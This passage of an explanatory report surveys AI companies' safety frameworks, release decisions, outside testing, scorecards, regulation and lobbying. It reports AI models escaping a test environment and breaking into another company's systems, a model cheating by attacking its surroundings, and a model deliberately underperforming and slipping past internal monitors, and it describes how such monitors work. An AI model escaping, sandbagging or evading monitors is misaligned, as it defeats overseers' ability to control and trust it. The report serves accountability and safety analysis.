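| Meta | 2025: "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk | 2026: more detail on threats, and provisions on loss of control | The 2025 thresholds covered only what Meta's model would "uniquely" enable |

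OpenAI's condition is narrower than Anthropic's. It requires a rival to have released a dangerous system, while Anthropic can go ahead if competitors are merely close behind. OpenAI also says it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

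### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous for that. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules. And some of the safeguards that later models might need could be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

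The policy also repeats the argument about careless rivals: if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The point about security is a good reason not to promise level 5 by a certain date. It doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, because the old policy required a pause if the company couldn't build a safeguard. The disagreement is about whether one company's pause would do any good. The simple race model gives Anthropic some support, since one completely safe team hardly lowered the chance of disaster in the model.

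Critics can reply that the promise was meant for times when it would be hard to keep. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it was tested. The change may also affect other companies. Anthropic takes some credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks, and if they followed its example then, they may do so again. The institute's reviewers thought the companies' retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change.

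*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing personally, defends the new version. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It says people mistakenly saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the original promise was weaker than it sounded, as will be true of any framework that a company can rewrite.

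### Military use

The companies have also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. That year Anthropic made exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four were seeking defence work by 2026, as were xAI and Mistral. The American government alleges that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

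Companies that supported these changes argued that democracies need the best AI to defend themselves. Some of their staff had joined under the earlier rules, but the companies changed those rules openly and had never promised to keep them forever.

Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted no such restrictions, and Anthropic lost its contract in early 2026. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

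This is the clearest case of a company keeping a voluntary limit even though doing so seriously hurt it. But a rule against autonomous weapons still permits a model to help choose targets, as long as a person approves each strike. According to the institute, Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach if even the chief executive doesn't know how a customer used the model.

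### What the law turns into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that ignores its own framework can therefore break the law and face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

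The law doesn't set the thresholds or the conditions under which a company must pause. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the California attorney general can't necessarily enforce everything in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Companies that sign must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This comes closer to a duty to stop than California's law does, but companies still propose their own standard for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic,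 Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent revenue rate.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal duties. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

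1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

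On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four central goals of their "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies should have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for board reviews are also in January.

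The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous, since the accord requires the company to fix problems but doesn't give the auditor a veto.

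In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and pass a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embed evaluators in the companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As in Anthropic's 2023 *Core views*, this promise depends on the company's own judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

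## How a model is cleared for use and release

Executives decide when a model is ready for release, and the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will have no veto. The process leading to that decision begins while the model is in training, and the company's own staff are often using the model before the process ends.

### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety framework, sets out most of the steps.

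Companies often deploy a new model internally at an early stage. Staff use it to write code or run experiments, and when it works as an agent, it may have access to the company's own systems. The main danger at this stage is the model's own behaviour, since a capable agent could sabotage research or break into other systems without help from a malicious user. OpenAI's framework therefore covers agents that will never be released, but only if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

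Staff run automated tests on the model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since attackers may later find better ways to use it. If the scores are worrying or unclear, staff can order slower tests, such as a laboratory study or an attack by experts.

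High scores can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had only recently become public. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

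Next, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a less well-known document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

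The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews all this. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or ask for stronger safeguards, though it is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them.

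The company publishes a system card with the model, but may change it later. OpenAI amended Astra's card at least twice in September, the month it released the model (OpenAI, 2026). One change covered updated alignment tests, and another added "dots", always-on agents built on the model.

A company that has promised to act on a bad test result has a reason to avoid finding one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the company's promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

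### Who can say no

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board, or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks | Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, by majority vote |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | Management, though Google hasn't made clear who has the last word | Alphabet's management |

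OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, but company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee may therefore depend for information on the executives whose decision it might have to reverse. It can demand further reports from them, but this helps only if it knows what to ask for.

Anthropic's board normally hears about a decision only after Amodei and the officer have made it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, which would at least make one person responsible for objecting.

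### What outside testers get

Outside testers can catch what a company's staff miss, or would rather not find. The institute's Summer 2026 survey and the companies' system cards give the terms for four recent models:

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Not given | Two to three weeks | Not given |
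| Type of access | A version without training to refuse harmful requests | Unreleased versions, with the full chain of thought for alignment tests | The model with relevant safety filters off | A version without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Right to publish | Free to publish tests of the released model, but OpenAI must approve pre-release results | After company review and possible redaction | DeepMind publishes its own summary | Not given |
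| Outside tests finished before broad internal use? | No | Not given | Not given | Yes |
| Released the version it tested? | Unknown | Yes | No, after minor changes | Yes |

A model with its filters turned off may still refuse to help with an attack because of its training, so a tester could underestimate what a more persistent attacker would get out of it. OpenAI and Meta gave their testers more access in this respect than DeepMind did.

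The testers' independence is harder to judge. OpenAI named only the American and British government institutes and METR as testers with no financial ties to it. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, because it was short of capacity and had a longer project under way with OpenAI. None of the private groups that did test the model is on OpenAI's list. They include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests biological abilities. OpenAI offers to pay its testers but says payment never depends on the results. One of Meta's testers was Scale AI, in which Meta is a major investor.

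OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include from outside reports, but this does not necessarily distort the findings. METR published its own report on an earlier assessment and said the changes OpenAI requested had not altered its conclusions.

Z.ai commissioned no outside tests, and the institute found no public sign of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. It also found no independent experts who had checked any of the nine companies' own tests of dangerous abilities in their latest models.

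OpenAI's testers finished after staff had started using GPT-5.5, which was too late to protect the company's own systems during that use, but they could still warn the public about the model.

Releasing a different version of a model from the one tested can be harmless. DeepMind described the changes it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release as very minor fine-tuning, but it didn't mention them in the model's summary card. OpenAI's answer to this question is unknown because the index prints Google's answer in its place.

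A more serious dispute concerns Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which Google updated on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the company's existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. The timing and the difference in scores make this plausible but don't prove it.

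### Less time for each step

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that staff had to squeeze the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting only days to test some models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

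OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

One outside tester had two to three weeks with GPT-5.5 in 2026. That is better than a few days, but it is the longest any outside tester had, and others may have had much less. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between February and late April. If a company releases a model every six weeks, a three-week outside test takes up half the time between releases. A tester who finds a problem in the last week has to persuade executives to delay a model whose successor is already in training.

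In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. These trials are among the best evidence of what a real attacker could do, but they take longer than automated tests, which can run overnight. Companies seem to drop them before other tests when releasing models in quick succession. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised one in its system cards since GPT-5.

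Companies save time by reusing safeguards. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones, which is reasonable if the new model is only slightly better than the last. Companies also reuse test results, as Google did for Deep Think. But several small improvements can add up to a large one without any release getting a full examination.

Reviewers and executives at the end of the process have more to lose from a month's delay when rivals also release models every few weeks, because the product may no longer be the best on the market when it arrives. The fast pace also makes system cards worse, because staff have to write them while test results are still coming in.

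### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

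The company answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. In its table of rules, the column describing the risk refers to models that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". But the column of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy and requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber abilities. On a strict reading, OpenAI may have broken the rule by using the model widely inside the company, whether or not it sold the model.

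The framework also addressed OpenAI's argument. A company can meet the misalignment standard by showing that its model can't act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for this. The critics have the better case, because on OpenAI's reading the lack of a good test made the model easier to clear, when it should have made it harder.

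It made little practical difference, because nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question before the launch. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise, so only the board or the foundation's committee could have overruled the chief executive. A delay would have cost OpenAI sales in one of its most competitive markets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early outside review of the 2025 text, had warned that the framework's sections on safeguards didn't say how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, and so weren't "much of a commitment".

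### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public in the spring of 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's executives could restrict the release in this way without asking anyone.

While holding back Mythos, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, so it still had a model to sell. Its risk assessment noted that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos. A company gives up much less by holding back its best model when a weaker one can still compete, so a company with a lead can more easily be cautious than one that is struggling to keep up.

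In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order the company to suspend it. The legal publication Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and could restore them on 1 July.

So the government stopped a model that had passed Anthropic's own process. Anthropic's immediate loss must have been far smaller than its total revenue for those 19 days, roughly $2.4 billion at the second-quarter rate of about $127 million a day, because customers could still use its older models. Some may have moved to a rival permanently, though. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company planning a release in 2026 therefore had to consider a possible government veto as well as its own safety rules.

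### OpenAI after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The models its customers used were evidently better guarded than some in its own research clusters. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

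In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes it much easier for staff on duty to stop an experiment than for the Safety Advisory Group to stop a product.

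On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. Axios broke the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules, but it let other Astra work continue. It therefore kept its commitment only if rules written within days count as adequate safeguards.

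OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore had to work out what a Critical model required while deciding whether this model was ready.

By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra safe enough to release. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures don't count the classifiers that also screen requests. OpenAI then recreated the conditions of the July incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without the safeguards that customers' models have, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

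OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a serious weakness. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

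Astra broke safety rules without being told to less often than Sol did, so releasing it was defensible. But OpenAI was relying on the model's good behaviour just as that behaviour became harder to check. OpenAI's own executives decided this trade-off was acceptable. The August pauses hurt OpenAI's research, but the episode delayed Astra by a few weeks at most.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. That month, OpenAI also began bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work on site, under rules covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Working on site could let the assessors examine a model before most staff are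 using it, if OpenAI brings them in early enough.

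## How well the promises have been kept

OpenAI's on-site assessors only began work in November 2026, so most of the evidence on whether companies keep their safety promises comes from outsiders reading what the companies choose to publish.

Suppose a company promises to screen conversations for people trying to make biological weapons. Outsiders can ask whether it has disclosed how the screening works, whether it screened all the conversations it was supposed to, and whether the screening would stop a determined attacker. They can also ask whether the world is any safer, since the attacker might just use another company's model. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others.

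Anthropic began using such classifiers in May 2025 and has described them in some detail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A scorecard based on public documents would have given the company full credit for the safeguard during those months.

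### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores on which they differed.

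The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.)

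A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept its promise. But only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and can't do, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect their models from theft.

Meta shows how much this matters. It met 20 of the 30 indicators and scored zero on all three for weight security, which cover cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Its total depends on what a zero on those three means:

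| Treatment of the three indicators | Calculation | Meta's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta failed them, as in the study | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Nobody knows, so leave them out | 20 of 27 | 74.1% |
| Meta did all three privately | 23 of 30 | 76.7% |

Meta's lower figure equals Google's published score, and its upper figure puts it level with Amazon. A company of Meta's size presumably does something about insider threats, but the public cannot check whether it does enough.

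A company can break some promises just by not disclosing information. OpenAI missed five indicators, two of which were for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. It had promised to publish this information, so it can't have kept that promise in private.

The scoring can also be too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, although most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft that year. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

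It's also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments asked. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

### The safety frameworks

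In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the commitments twelve companies made after the Seoul summit. They scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "may consider" earned lower marks than firm commitments.

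Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Low scores against nuclear industry standards aren't surprising in such a young field, but falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, because each provision needed to reach that score already appears in at least one company's framework. The gap is widest for governance, where the best existing provisions would earn 75% and the median score is 20%. Appointing an executive risk officer or setting up internal audit doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic describes such an officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit.

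Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes the frameworks hard to enforce, because nobody can show that a company exceeded a limit it never stated.

The study covers the text of the frameworks, not what the companies do. Meta scored 21% to Google DeepMind's 20% because Meta wrote more explicit commitments, but broader scorecards put DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the general promise to pause.

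Stelling and colleagues mention some clear failures. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in the draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published a month later, omitted them.

### The AI Safety Index

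The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts, who each graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

The overall grades appear below next to the results of the two earlier studies:

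| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | None | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None | F |
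| Mistral | Did not sign | None | F |

The institute seems to round grades down. Anthropic's score of 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 was just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-.

Anthropic's B+ for sharing information was the best grade any company got in any area. Companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, DeepMind got a D, and every other company failed. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

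The four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. One reviewer complained that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and the institute thinks this encourages a race to the bottom. So the companies with the highest-scoring frameworks had also given up some of the most important promises in them.

The institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. It set no fixed weights for the indicators and kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it isn't neutral. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company endorsed the statement calling for that ban and whether it answered the institute's survey. These choices could easily affect a close ranking, but they can't explain why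 the three leaders are so far ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

None of these scorecards tests whether a company's reasoning about danger is sound. METR has tested Anthropic's reasoning, using non-public material that Anthropic let it read.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

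Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument about misalignment. Roughly, it runs:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about isn't expected to do much harm.
3. A severe hidden flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
4. A severe hidden flaw that appears only in certain situations isn't expected to do much harm.
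5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known flaws or from those that appear only in certain situations. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a flaw that is hidden and pervasive.

For the third step, Anthropic combines four weaker arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the new models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If two tests each catch 80% of badly misaligned models and their failures are unrelated, 4% of such models get past both. But 20% get past both if models evade the tests by recognising them, and any model that recognises one also recognises the other. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

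Overall, the company now rated the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

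METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but accepted little of its argument. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reason METR found most convincing gets weaker as models become more capable.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

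METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its own judgment of when a model has crossed its AI research threshold. Anthropic was also less sure than before, because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to be informative.

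Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, even with all of it available to them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

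METR's published criticisms are good evidence that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. But it cannot make the company act on them, so Gyges is right that this arrangement is much weaker than bank supervision, which Amodei has cited as a precedent.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. Even a better auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the model was safe.

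### What the companies asked of lawmakers

A law that binds everyone would address the companies' stated worry about careless rivals, so what they ask of lawmakers is a good test of whether that worry is sincere. They may still have sound objections to a particular bill.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. A year later, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules instead of individual states. Google and Meta also objected, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

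Anthropic asked lawmakers to amend California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly so that the state could not sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Lawmakers accepted several of its suggestions, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI's support for federal rules is less convincing because it has not asked for strict ones. In March 2025 it proposed protecting companies from state laws on frontier models if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That May, Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing for a ten-year ban on state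 regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

California then turned to SB 53, a milder law on safety frameworks, which Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to similar federal or European arrangements. Meta set up a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections, to support California candidates friendly to AI, and said the state's regulations could stifle innovation.

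Amodei has since said that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53 than the version that passed, and that supporting it was politically dangerous at the time. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, did accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. That motive is a weak explanation for Anthropic's support of SB 53, because the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

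Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained in June 2025 that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical breaches, which might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the bill closer to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version she signed that December.

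Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million, made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress. It argued that state laws like his would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its biggest donors. He gives his own money rather than the company's, but that is unlikely to reassure a lawmaker considering a similar bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

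The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It recommended that OpenAI and DeepMind align their policy positions with their safety commitments. It made no such recommendation to Anthropic, but its index came out before the autumn leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress.

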